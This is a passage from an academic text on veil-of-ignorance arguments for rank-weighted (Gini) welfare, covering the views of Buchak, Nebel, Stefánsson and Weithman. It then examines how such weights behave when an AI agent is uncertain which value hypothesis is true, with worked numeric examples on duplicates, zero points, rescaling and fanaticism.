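The users in these experiments are species, simulated traffic, computers, products, resources and crops, not people, and the researchers chose both the rank weights and the scales. In the gathering task, a stone is worth 0.4 and a gem is worth 1, which helps determine which resource counts as worst off. The results show that agents can learn to maximize a given Gini function with 2 to 16 objectives, though not reliably. Whether the people affected by a real system would consider the result fair is a question these experiments can't answer.

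## Arguments that derive fairness weights from attitudes to risk

A well-known thought experiment connects fairness among people with caution about uncertainty. Suppose you must choose between X, Y and Z, knowing what A, B and C would each get but not which of them you are. Each distribution among three people then becomes a gamble for one person. X, for example, gives you 10 if you are A, 8 if you are B and 0 if you are C.

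Rawls called this lack of knowledge the *veil of ignorance*, and called the situation of the people behind it the *original position*. People who don't know their own place in society can't favor it, so even a self-interested choice should be impartial. Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, but he and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Harsanyi's mean and Rawls's minimum

Harsanyi assumes that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person, that everyone agrees on how good each person's life would be, and that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility. The expected utility of any distribution is then its mean, which for X is (10 + 8 + 0)/3 = 6. The chooser therefore ranks distributions by their means and picks X.

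Rawls denies that the chooser can assign any probabilities. He thinks maximin is reasonable when she also cares little about gains above what it guarantees and the other options could leave her much worse off than that. She therefore picks Y, and Rawls concludes that society should give priority to the worst-off. He applies this priority to goods such as income and opportunity rather than to utility, and only after everyone has basic liberties.

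In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) agrees with Harsanyi that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone and that utilities are comparable, but replaces his decision rule with one that lies between expected utility and maximin.

### Buchak's five premises

Her argument has five premises:

1. People in the original position agree on the utility of each outcome for each person.
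2. They give themselves an equal chance of being each person.
3. They maximize risk-weighted expected utility.
4. They have the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.
5. Their preferences determine how we ought to distribute benefits.

She concludes that we should rank distributions by *rank-weighted utilitarianism*, with weights that match this cautious attitude to risk. When the weights decrease from worst-off to best-off, this rule is the same as generalized Gini welfare.

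Buchak assumes the first two premises without argument. She regards equal chances as a way of treating people equally, not as an estimate of anything.

*Risk-weighted expected utility* has the same formula as rank-dependent utility, and Buchak calls the distortion function a *risk function*, r. Quiggin had already considered putting his own version of the theory behind the veil of ignorance, but he found the idea unconvincing because he interpreted distorted probabilities as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs and saw no reason why these should govern social choices. Buchak thinks the risk function represents a person's decision about how far good possibilities make up for bad ones, rather than a belief. A person who knows how likely each outcome is and how much she values it must still make this decision, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can make it differently.

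Behind the veil, this formula becomes the Gini formula, because the chance of doing at least as well as the person in a given position is just a share of the population. With n people, the person in position k from the bottom gets the weight

r((n − k + 1)/n) − r((n − k)/n).

If the chooser squares probabilities, these are the ordinary Gini weights, so she picks Z.

Buchak compares two policies for a large population. Under the unequal policy, 20 percent of people have a utility of 1, 50 percent have 4, 29 percent have 6 and 1 percent have 7. Under the equal policy, everyone has 4. The unequal policy has a mean of 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser narrowly prefers it. A chooser who squares probabilities values it at 3.10, so she prefers the equal policy, as Rawls's chooser does. If the equal policy gave everyone 2, she would switch to the unequal one, but Rawls's chooser would still prefer the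 equal one.

### Taking risks for a stranger

Buchak's argument requires one risk function for everybody, but reasonable people differ in how cautious they are. She bases the choice of function on how we make decisions for people we don't know well.

Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him with moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks he could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that you should choose ice for him unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

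Suppose relief is worth 10, mild pain 5, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. Heat then has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4.5. If you square the probabilities, ice is better by 4.25 to 2.5, and heat is better only if the probability of a pulled muscle is below about 0.36.

Buchak's *Risk Principle* requires you to use a person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She contrasts deciding whether to risk using heat on someone's shoulder with buying ice cream for someone who may prefer chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavor is the default, and learning that most people like chocolate could be reason enough to buy it. But learning that most people would risk the heat should not be reason enough to use it if a sizable minority would refuse.

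The example gives only limited support for risk-weighting, because someone who maximizes expected utility can also choose ice if she thinks intense pain is bad enough. The numbers above rule this out, but our intuitions about the shoulder may not.

"The most cautious attitude within reason" also has a technical problem, because it can give a better-off person more weight than a worse-off one. Buchak constructs it by taking, at every probability, the lowest value that any reasonable risk function gives. Suppose there are four people, and two risk functions are reasonable. From worst-off to best-off, one gives the weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the other gives 10/16, 2/16, 2/16 and 2/16. The construction then gives 10/16, 2/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the second-best-off person gets more weight than the person just below her. Buchak tentatively assumes that the resulting risk function is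 convex, which rules this out, but the argument does not guarantee it.

The Risk Principle helps to explain a puzzling difference between people's attitudes to fairness and to risk. In an experiment by Eric Nord on the distribution of health outcomes, people counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off, but most were much less cautious about their own health. Buchak argues that each person may take whatever risks she likes for herself, while society must use the most cautious reasonable attitude, and almost by definition most people are less cautious than that. She concedes that Nord's evidence about risk is hard to interpret because the experimenters assumed that people maximize expected utility.

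Rawls charged that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons because it treats trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one life. Buchak uses the same distinction to answer this charge. She holds that a person may accept a worse result in one possible future for a better one in another, but that nobody else may make that decision for them, and that society may not move benefits between people on the same terms.

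### Why preferences behind the veil should count

Buchak offers two defenses of the premise that these preferences determine what is fair. One is that the veil removes whatever distorts moral judgment. People behind it don't know who they are and set aside any affection for others. If Alice's happiness depended on Bob's, counting her concern for him would give his interests extra weight. Buchak thinks people's actual attitudes to risk should be set aside for a similar reason. We first work out what each person has a claim to, and people can then gamble with their shares or give them away.

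Buchak's other defense is that anyone who would have done better under another policy is owed a justification, and a worse-off person is owed a stronger one. Better-off people can easily accept losing 10 units so that worse-off people gain 20, and can still accept losing 20 so that worse-off people gain 10. But they may reasonably object to losing 2,000 so that worse-off people gain 10. Maximin gives this objection no weight, which is why Buchak considers maximin too extreme.

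The defense based on complaints is appealing, but it makes the veil look unnecessary. If a worse-off person's complaint deserves more weight, that is already a reason for rank weights, regardless of attitudes to risk. This defense is close to Buchak's later case for relative priority, which does not use the veil.

### When the distributions themselves are uncertain

Buchak considers only distributions whose results are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what happens when we don't know which distribution a policy will produce.

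Rank weights seem at first to reconcile fairness with what everyone prefers, if people apply the same weights to their own risks. Suppose that one policy gives Ann and Bob 3 each, and another gives one of them 8 and the other 0, depending on a coin toss. With a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off person and 1/4 on the better-off person, welfare is 3 under the safe policy and 2 under the risky one, however the coin lands. If Ann and Bob maximize expected utility, both prefer the risky policy, by 4 to 3, which conflicts with the welfare ranking. If they instead give the same weights to their own worse and better outcomes, each values the risky policy at 2 and the safe one at 3, in agreement with the welfare ranking.

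It returns in other cases. Nebel describes three ways to evaluate an uncertain policy with rank weights:

- The *ex post* method calculates welfare in each state of the world, then applies the risk function to the results.
- The *ex ante* method calculates each person's risk-weighted expected utility, then applies rank weights to the two people.
- The *veiled* method treats being a particular person in a particular state as one possibility, and applies the risk function once to the whole list.

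The ex post and ex ante methods resemble expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns, except that they also give extra weight to bad luck. The table shows four of Nebel's policies, renamed P, Q, R and S, for two people, Cat and Dan. The two states are equally likely, and each entry gives Cat's utility first. With four possibilities, the veiled method uses the weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

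| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities in state 1 | 32, 32 | 32, 28 | 24, 32 | 52, 24 |
| Utilities in state 2 | 56, 24 | 60, 32 | 56, 32 | 24, 52 |
| Welfare in state 1 | 32 | 29 | 26 | 31 |
| Welfare in state 2 | 32 | 39 | 38 | 31 |
| Value to Cat | 38 | 39 | 32 | 31 |
| Value to Dan | 26 | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| Ex post value | 32 | 31.5 | 29 | 31 |
| Ex ante value | 29 | 31.5 | 32 | 31 |
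| Veiled value | 30 | 32 | 30 | 31 |

The ex post method ranks P above Q, although both Cat and Dan prefer Q. They would prefer it under any plausible decision theory, because Q gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of utility. The method penalizes Q because its total welfare is uncertain.

The ex ante method ranks R above Q, although Q leads to a better distribution in both states. Nebel imagines that we could learn the true state by turning over a napkin. Since we would choose Q whatever we saw, the ex ante method implies that we should not look.

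Nebel argues that someone behind the veil would use the veiled method, because she cares only about which outcomes she might get and how likely each is. This method correctly ranks Q above both P and R, but it makes both kinds of mistake elsewhere. It ranks S above P, although P has higher welfare in both states, and ranks S above R, although both Cat and Dan prefer R. It also treats S the same as a policy that gives Cat 52 and Dan 24 in both states, since both produce the same list of outcomes.

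The mistakes don't depend on these particular weights. Suppose that two people can have either 32 each or 16 and 64, while two others have either 32 each or 80 each. With the ordinary Gini weights, welfare is:

| | Others have 32 each | Others have 80 each |
|---|---|---|
| First two have 32 each | 32 | 44 |
| First two have 16 and 64 | 27 | 47 |

Welfare is higher if the first two people are equal when the others have 32 and unequal when the others have 80. If a coin toss decides what the others have, a policy that follows this pattern has a welfare of 32 or 47. The reverse policy has a welfare of 27 or 44, which is worse however the coin lands. But every individual has the same chances of the same utilities under both policies, and so does the person behind the veil, who is therefore indifferent between them.

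The veil hides which utilities occur together. This doesn't matter if, as utilitarians believe, the utilities of unaffected people have no bearing on which distribution is better. Rank weights violate that condition, as the example of Ann, Bob and Cecil showed, so using them requires the information that the veil removes.

The argument fails at the last of Buchak's five premises, that preferences behind the veil determine how we ought to distribute benefits. Buchak restricts this premise to distributions whose results are certain. But people behind the veil also have preferences about policies with uncertain results, and it is hard to see why these should carry no moral authority when their other preferences do. The restricted argument also applies to very few real policies, because almost all of them have uncertain results.

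A defender of rank weights could also give up the veil and justify the weights directly by the stronger complaints of the worse-off. Nebel accepts that his results don't refute rank weights, either for people or for gambles. The defender would then have to choose between the ex post and ex ante methods. The ex ante method fits Buchak's emphasis on complaints better, since a policy that everyone would reject is hard to justify to anyone, but it requires accepting policies that are sure to turn out worse.

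### Unknown chances

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, questions a different part of the argument. He supposes that people behind the veil have some idea of their chances of being in each position but are unsure of them. They may then be averse to *ambiguity*, preferring known chances to unknown ones, as most people do with Ellsberg's urns.

In Stefánsson's example, one coin is fair and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Many people would pay more for a bet on heads with the fair coin, although their credence in heads is 1/2 for both. Stefánsson regards this as aversion to a risky chance, because the second coin's chance of heads is either 0 or 1, which has the same average as the fair coin's chance but a wider spread. If so, the Risk Principle requires people behind the veil to be as averse to ambiguity as is reasonable. Risk-weighted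 expected utility can't represent this attitude, so he uses a theory he developed with Richard Bradley, in which people can care about chances as well as outcomes.

When a patient dies because the hospital had only one kidney to give, many people think it matters whether he had the same chance of getting it as everyone else. *Chance neutrality* is the opposing view that, once we know the outcome, the earlier chances make no difference to how good it is. Stefánsson proves that, on his theory, anyone who accepts chance neutrality must be indifferent to ambiguity.

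Behind the veil, a person's chance of belonging to a group is the group's share of the population. Caring about chances therefore becomes caring about the distribution, and Stefánsson arrives at *distribution-sensitive utilitarianism*. The value of a distribution D is

the sum over groups of (share of the population) × (utility of belonging to the group when the distribution is D).

Rank weights keep each person's utility fixed and change how much it counts. In Stefánsson's formula, a group counts in proportion to its size, but the value of belonging to it depends on what everyone else has. In his example, when we know nothing about the rest of society, belonging to a well-off group has a utility of 9 and belonging to a worse-off group has a utility of 4. If we learn that the population is split evenly between them, the utilities fall to 3 and 2, and the distribution is worth 2.5. He classifies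 this as a form of egalitarianism. Under chance neutrality, the utilities would stay at 9 and 4, and the distribution would be worth their average, 6.5, as in ordinary utilitarianism.

The theory can still agree with rank weights about every distribution whose results are certain, because its formula doesn't specify how the utilities depend on the distribution. For X, if we multiply C's 0 by 5/3, leave B's 8 unchanged and multiply A's 10 by 1/3, the average is 3.78, the same as X's Gini value.

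It is also doubtful that ambiguity aversion favors equality. When Stefánsson turns the coins into distributions, the fair coin becomes a society where half the people have excellent lives and half have lives barely worth living. The other coin becomes a gamble in which either everyone has an excellent life or everyone has a life barely worth living. An ambiguity-averse person prefers the guaranteed split, but someone who dislikes inequality would more naturally prefer the gamble, which leads to equality either way. If the lives have utilities of 10 and 0, the split has a Gini value of 2.5, while the gamble yields a value of 10 or 0, an average of 5. Ambiguity aversion can explain why the distribution matters, but any preference for equality must come from something else, such as the general risk aversion that Stefánsson also assumes.

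### How many people are in each class

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the equal-chance premise, at least for Rawls's question of which principles should govern society's basic institutions. If 60 percent of people belong to the upper class, an equal chance of being anyone means a 0.6 chance of being upper-class. People behind the veil would therefore have to know what share of people would be in each class under each principle, whereas to apply maximin they only need to know how the worst-off would fare.

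Weithman doubts that anyone could have this information for a principle such as maximizing average utility. The sizes of the classes would depend on the wages needed to fill essential jobs, on how people weigh work against leisure, and on how much their satisfaction depends on what others have. Labor markets need not settle at the wages that maximize average utility, and nobody can reliably predict where they will settle.

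He also answers a defense from Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. That paper separates two reasons for attending to the worst case: pessimism when we lack precise probabilities, and caution even when we have them. Buchak argues that caution is the better basis for Rawls's principle. In a passage Weithman quotes, she imagines discovering a law of human behavior under which a certain arrangement always puts 60 percent of people in the upper class and 20 percent in each of two other classes. Knowing these sizes could not bias you the way knowing your own class could. If the sizes don't matter morally, the decision rule can ignore them, so there is no need to hide them behind the veil.

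Weithman replies that the veil is supposed to do more than prevent bias. Any such law would hold only under particular economic, cultural and technological conditions. People who relied on it would be choosing a principle for societies with those conditions, so they couldn't use the principle to criticize the conditions themselves, such as an unfair balance of power between employers and workers. He accepts that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

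His objection is strong against people who choose a principle by predicting its effects, but they could compare complete distributions instead, as Harsanyi's chooser does. A complete distribution includes the number of people at each level, so comparing X with Z requires no forecasts about wages. A government would need forecasts to apply the resulting ranking, but it would also need some to apply maximin.

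### From uncertainty to fairness

Each of these arguments derives a view about fairness from a view about rational choice under uncertainty. Harsanyi derives the mean from expected utility, and Rawls derives priority for the worst-off from maximin. Buchak derives rank weights for people from the assumption that rank weights are rational for gambles. Anyone who doubts that assumption can reject her third premise, and the rest of the argument gives them no reason to accept it. An agent that is unsure which value hypothesis is true therefore can't use the argument to justify rank weights, because it would be assuming what it needs to prove.

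The argument doesn't work in reverse either. If the Gini weights are right for people, then someone behind the veil who squares probabilities will reach the right answer even if her attitude to risk is irrational. A person can consistently think that the worse-off have stronger claims and still maximize expected utility in her own life.

Buchak thinks that judgments about fairness give her premises some support, because the premises predict what people say about health better than expected utility does. But she counts this as support for the Risk Principle, which concerns caution on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. An agent that doesn't know which value hypothesis is true is more like the person buying ice cream, and in that case Buchak thinks there is no default. If the shop also sold a flavor that the acquaintance would find acceptable either way, caution might favor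 it, but the argument takes for granted how much caution would be rational.

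## How value hypotheses differ from people

Weymark's anonymity and transfer axioms are conditions on how a society should treat its members. Both need a new defense if the candidate objectives A, B and C are rival guesses at one true objective. The agent also has to decide how many hypotheses to count and what it means for a score under one hypothesis to be lower than a score under another, and both problems are less serious with people.

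### Equal treatment

With the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, X loses to Z because its score of 0 under C gets 5/9 of the weight, although the agent's credence in C is only 0.1. X would still lose if that credence were 0.8 or 0.001, whereas squaring the credences makes X win.

C has the lowest score under every option, though B ties with it under Y, so the agent always acts as if it were more than half sure that C is true. A person with C's scores would be badly off whatever happened, and someone who believes in rank weights would give her priority for that reason. But a hypothesis may have low scores simply because whoever wrote it down used small numbers.

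Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, model an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as a person in a social choice problem, weighted by the agent's credence in it, and point out that maximin doesn't use these weights. Pure rank weights don't depend on them either. Wolfgang Schwarz calls it "obviously absurd" to require that swapping an option's results between two states of the world make no difference if the agent has probabilities.

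Equal treatment makes more sense if the agent has no credences. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes ordered weighted averaging for people whose evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020) considers one such person, who is choosing her first credences. Her options are lists of credences, and a list's score under each hypothesis is its accuracy if that hypothesis is true. *Epistemic Risk and Picking Priors I* (2022) defends the rule for choosing first credences.

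If an agent measures accuracy by squared error and her rank weights fall from the worst score to the best, the rank-weighted rule recommends equal credences in all the hypotheses. But as she gathers evidence, her credences will become unequal, and she will no longer be justified in ignoring them.

### Listing a hypothesis twice

Suppose that a designer includes A in the list twice, in two wordings that give every option the same score. The ordinary Gini weights for four entries are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16:

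| Option | Scores with A twice, worst first | Value with A once | Value with A twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 8, 10, 10 | 3.78 | 5.00 |
| Y | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| Z | 3, 5, 5, 9 | 4.33 | 4.38 |

The agent now chooses X instead of Z. This would be reasonable if the extra entry were a second person with A's tastes, because X would give two people 10 each instead of 5. But the entry is only a second wording of A, so there is no second person to benefit. With distorted credences, the two wordings share A's credence of 0.6, and the agent still chooses Z.

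An agent without credences can't fix the problem this way. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof of Hurwicz and Arrow's result that, if duplicates make no difference, only the best and worst scores can matter. Suppose two options score (0, 10) and (10, 0) under two hypotheses. If we treat the hypotheses equally, the options tie. If we then split the second hypothesis into two wordings, the scores become (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0), and the options must still tie. Equal treatment also lets us reorder (10, 0, 0) as (0, 0, 10). So scoring 10 under two hypotheses is no better than scoring 10 under one, and anything in between, such as (0, 5, 10), must tie with both.

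This conclusion is hard to accept because (0, 10, 10) Pareto-dominates (0, 0, 10). An agent with a transitive ranking can't combine equal treatment, indifference to duplicates and a strict preference for dominating options. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this conflict to argue against indifference to duplicates, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* supports his position.

For value hypotheses, the condition that splitting a hypothesis changes nothing seems like the wrong one to drop. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other. An agent with credences can drop equal treatment of hypotheses instead. If it derives rank-dependent weights from squared cumulative credences, splitting a hypothesis still changes nothing, and dominating options always rank higher as long as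 every hypothesis has a positive credence.

Gravel and Marchant study rank-dependent weights for decisions under ignorance in which each option is a set of possible results. A set contains each result only once, but the weighted value can still violate dominance. The set for Y is {4, 5}, which is worth 4.25 with the weights 3/4 and 1/4. If we raise Y's score under B from 4 to 4.01, the set becomes {4, 4.01, 5}, and its value falls to 4.11 with the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

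Copies of a hypothesis are harmless if their numbers are proportional to the credences. Suppose the list contains A six times, B three times and C once. The Gini weights for ten entries are 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1, each divided by 100. In X, C gets 0.19, the three copies of B get 0.45 in total and the six copies of A get 0.36, so X is worth 7.2, the same as with squared credences.

An agent that draws a long list of reward functions at random, using its credences as probabilities, will get roughly these proportions. So the duplicate objection applies to plain ordered weighted averaging over a list written by hand, but not over random draws.

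### Zero points

Adding 6 to every score under C makes ordered weighted averaging rank X above Z, but for a value hypothesis, such a change may be meaningless. If every run lasts ten steps with no discounting, adding 0.6 to C's reward at each step adds 6 to the return of every policy. An agent certain of C would behave the same with either version, so nobody could tell from its behavior which version is correct.

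Social choice theorists classify rules by the changes of scale that leave their rankings unaffected. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, consider the case where everyone's utility is measured in the same unit but each person's zero can move independently. We can then compare one person's gain with another's loss, but we can't say which of them is worse off. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism needs only comparisons of gains and losses. Rank weights also need comparisons of levels to determine who is worse off.

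If a rule treats all hypotheses equally and ignores where each one sets its zero point, it must rank options by their mean score. Maskin credits this theorem to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a study of decisions without probabilities. For example, the options (8, 2) and (5, 5) must tie. Subtracting 3 from both options' scores under the first hypothesis doesn't change their ranking, and it gives (5, 2) and (2, 5), which tie by equal treatment. The same argument works for any two options with the same mean.

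Fodor and colleagues cite an earlier result that weighted means, such as expected value, are the only rules left if the hypotheses can have unequal weights. The result assumes that raising a score never lowers the overall value, and that when all the scores are equal, the overall value is that score. So an agent can't give low scores any extra weight if it values each option separately and thinks its hypotheses' zero points are arbitrary.

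Distorting the credences doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the credences in A, B and C are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the agent squares them, Z beats X by 4.34 to 4.24. Adding 6 to the scores under C then puts X ahead by 7.30 to 6.44.

With the original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, however, squaring selects X wherever the zeros are. An option's value is its lowest expected value over the core, and under every list of credences in the core, X's expected value exceeds Z's by at least 0.78 and Y's by at least 2.84. Moving a hypothesis's zero adds the same amount to every option's expected value under a given list, so it doesn't change these gaps. An agent can therefore check whether the zero points matter before trying to compare them.

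If they do matter, the agent has to compare levels. For people, Arrow suggested judgments of *extended sympathy*, such as that it is better to be me in one situation than you in another. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that everyone would agree about such judgments, but the question at least makes sense for people, whereas nobody can be in the position of a hypothesis.

The nearest equivalent is to ask whether X would be a worse result if C were true than Y would be if A were true. This is manageable if the hypotheses are guesses about how much pain a treatment causes, because pain provides a common scale. It is much harder if they are rival moral theories. Each theory is supposed to be the whole standard of value, so it's unclear what further standard could compare results across theories.

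Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that equal treatment also becomes ineffective when scores can't overlap. Their example is a firm whose payoff can be 0 or 1 in a recession and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Maximin ranks the firm's options by their recession payoffs alone. But a rule that ignores the recession and applies maximin to the boom also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Equal treatment can't rule out this second rule, because the firm can never swap a payoff of 0 in a recession with one of 20 in a boom. If the payoff ranges overlap, Puppe and Schlag recover maximin by adding certainty independence.

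If one value hypothesis, C, always scored low and could never score as high as another, A, treating the two equally would give the agent no reason to concentrate on C rather than on A.

### Putting hypotheses on a common scale

A designer can try to make the scores comparable by rescaling them. With the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, four common ways of doing this produce different winners:

| Scale for each hypothesis | X | Y | Z | Winner |
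|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.78 | 4.11 | 4.33 | Z |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.36 | X |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −0.45 | −0.90 | −0.16 | Z |
| Minus the shortfall from the best option | −2.56 | −4.44 | −3.11 | X |
| Gain over the worst option | 1.89 | 0.44 | 1.56 | X |

Setting each hypothesis's worst option to 0 and its best to 1 assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally under every hypothesis. This assumption is plainly wrong if A concerns people's lives and C concerns the color of the furniture. Summing people's utilities on this scale is called *relative utilitarianism*. d'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's objection that adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option comes first.

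The same thing happens here. Suppose we add an option W that scores 0 under A, B and C. No hypothesis ranks it above X, Y or Z, so the agent would never need to choose it. But adding W widens the range of scores under A from 5–10 to 0–10, and under B from 4–9 to 0–9. Z's value rises to 0.64 and X's only to 0.41, so Z wins.

d'Aspremont and Gevers think that the objection is weaker if the options include the worst outcome imaginable for each person. A designer could likewise use the best and worst possible policies, rather than those on a shortlist, to set the range. That works only if each hypothesis has a best and a worst policy, and it still assumes that the stakes are equal.

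Variance scaling subtracts a hypothesis's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so that the options' scores are equally spread out under every hypothesis. It is less sensitive to a single extreme option than range scaling, but it depends on every option in the list. Adding several near copies of X would change the means and standard deviations, even though the agent would have no new kind of option.

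Measuring shortfalls from the best option seems more natural for value hypotheses than for people. The shortfall under a hypothesis is what the agent loses by not knowing the true objective, and a shortfall of zero means it did as well as it could have. With people, someone who gets 50 out of a possible 100 has a larger shortfall than someone who gets nothing out of a possible 10, but few people would give the first person priority.

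Using shortfalls removes the effect of zero points but not of units. Doubling every score under C raises X's shortfall there from 4 to 8, and Z then wins. Adding an option can also change the winner. If we add an option V with scores of 0, 0 and 7, X's shortfall under C rises from 4 to 7 and Z's from 1 to 4. Z then beats X, with a weighted shortfall of 4.11 against X's 4.22, even though V comes last.

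*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, and *maximin joy* means choosing the one with the largest worst-case gain. Puppe and Schlag show that the axiomatic foundations of both rules need payoff ranges that overlap across states, even though the rules use only differences within each state.

The choice of scale can matter even more when credences are extreme. In an example from Szabo and colleagues, a robot in a burning building can save one person it can see in the right-hand room, or break into the left-hand room, where there is an even chance that four people are trapped. Its credence is 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a deontological one:

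| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory it treats as almost certainly false, a problem called *fanaticism*. Squaring the credences makes the problem slightly worse by raising the deontological theory's weight to about 0.02. If we instead set each theory's worst option to 0 and its best to 1, the left room wins by 0.99 to 0.01.

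Szabo and colleagues reject this simple solution because they think the large numbers represent the real force of a duty. They recommend trimmed means or medians, which use ranks to reduce the influence of extreme scores. But the weighted median equals the score under any hypothesis with a credence above 1/2. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in hypotheses A, B and C, the scores under B and C would have no effect, however much was at stake.

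### Transfers and coin tosses

Moving one unit in X from A to C raises Gini welfare. If A and C are people, A loses a unit and C gains one. If they are hypotheses, the result is worth 9 instead of 10 if A is true and 1 instead of 0 if C is true, and at most one of these changes is real. Since A is six times as probable as C, the expected value falls by 0.5. The value with squared credences also falls, from 7.20 to 7.03.

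To keep the expected value at 8.4, the agent would have to gain six units under C for each unit it gave up under A. The scores would then be (9, 8, 6), and their value with squared credences would be 7.98, so a cautious agent would make this exchange. A version of the transfer axiom therefore applies to hypotheses, in which the agent prefers a narrower range of results with the same expected value, but it needs a different justification. If A and C were people, the gap between 10 and 0 would mean that C was much worse off than A, but for hypotheses it measures only how much depends on which one is true. If C is false, nobody has a score of 0 to complain about.

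In the earlier example, going left gives 1 to A and 0 to B, and going right does the reverse. If A and B are people, tossing a fair coin to choose gives each a chance of getting 1. If they are hypotheses with equal credences, the coin raises the welfare of expected returns but doesn't improve the agent's prospects, because going left already has an even chance of being worth 1. If the credence in A is 0.6, the coin makes the agent's prospects worse than going left would, because it lowers the chance of getting 1 from 0.6 to 0.5.

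Repeated coin tosses can hedge between hypotheses. Over 100 episodes, always going left is worth either 100 or 0, depending on which hypothesis is true. Tossing a coin each time is worth about 50 under either hypothesis, because the tosses vary while the true objective stays the same. Alternating between left and right would guarantee exactly 50. Tossing a coin once and going the same way every time provides no hedge, because the total is still 100 or 0. So an agent that wants to reduce its exposure to one hypothesis should consider its total return over all episodes, not the expected return within each.

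Under some further conditions, an agent with no credences that values hedging must follow maximin. Milnor's convexity condition, like uncertainty aversion, requires that mixing two equally good options never make things worse. By equal treatment, (0, 0, 8) ties with (0, 8, 0), so their average, (0, 4, 4), must be at least as good as either. If duplicates make no difference, only the best and worst scores matter, so lowering the best score from 8 to 4 does no harm. We can repeat the argument to lower it to 2, then to 1, and so on. Given continuity, the best score can't matter at all, so the agent must rank options by their worst scores alone and can't be moderately cautious. Maskin attributes this theorem to Milnor as well.

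### When several people's values are uncertain

Many agents have to consider several people and are also unsure what those people want. Suppose a system controls the heating in a home that Gita and Hugo share. It knows that one of them loves heat and the other can't stand it, but it has a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. Each entry below gives Gita's utility first:

| Setting | Gita loves heat | Hugo loves heat |
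|---|---|---|
| Warm | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Mild | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

If the worse-off person gets a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4, the result depends on the order of calculation. If the system first averages each person's utility over the hypotheses, the warm setting gives both people 5 and wins 5 to 4. If it first applies the rank weights within each hypothesis, the warm setting scores 2.5 under each hypothesis, so the mild setting wins.

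This resembles the choice between the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare. With ordinary chance, averaging first can be justified because everyone may prefer the resulting policy in advance. That justification is much weaker here because Gita and Hugo know their own tastes. One of them is certain to be miserable in a warm home. The system has no information about which one, but that lack of information gives the person no chance of enjoying the warmth and seems a poor reason to call the setting fair. Applying the rank weights within each hypothesis before averaging therefore seems better.

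Averaging first is more defensible when people share the agent's uncertainty. For example, two patients may not know which of two treatments would be better for them, and both may prefer the same gamble.

Blackorby and colleagues present a version of Harsanyi's theorem for uncertain prospects. It assumes that each person and society maximize expected utility using the same probabilities. If the social ranking is anonymous and places whatever everyone prefers in advance higher, it must be utilitarian. Under utilitarianism, the order of averaging makes no difference. But Gita and Hugo don't share the system's probabilities, so the theorem gives the system no reason to abandon rank weights.

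An agent that is also cautious about the hypotheses can come into conflict with the people it serves. *Collective decision under ignorance* (2021) considers people who know only that the true probabilities lie in a certain set. If individuals and society both use maximin, or a mixture of the worst and best cases, society can respect unanimous preferences only if one person's preferences decide everything.

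The conflict can arise with two patients who don't know which of two hypotheses about a drug is true. The drug would give the first patient a utility of 2 under one hypothesis and 8 under the other, and the second patient the reverse. Without the drug, each would get 3. If both patients judge by the worst case, both prefer to go without it, by 3 to 2. A doctor who averages the two patients' utilities under each hypothesis and then judges by the worst case prefers the drug, by 5 to 3.

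Keeping people and hypotheses separate also reduces the comparisons the agent has to make. If it applies rank weights only to people and uses ordinary credences for the hypotheses, it needs to know who is worse off within each hypothesis, and the scores need a common unit across hypotheses but not a common zero. For example, adding 6 to both people's utilities whenever Gita is the one who loves heat raises the value of each setting by 3, whether the agent averages over people or hypotheses first, so the ranking of settings doesn't change. If the agent also applies rank weights to the hypotheses, or sorts every combination of person and hypothesis into one list, the scores need a common zero too.

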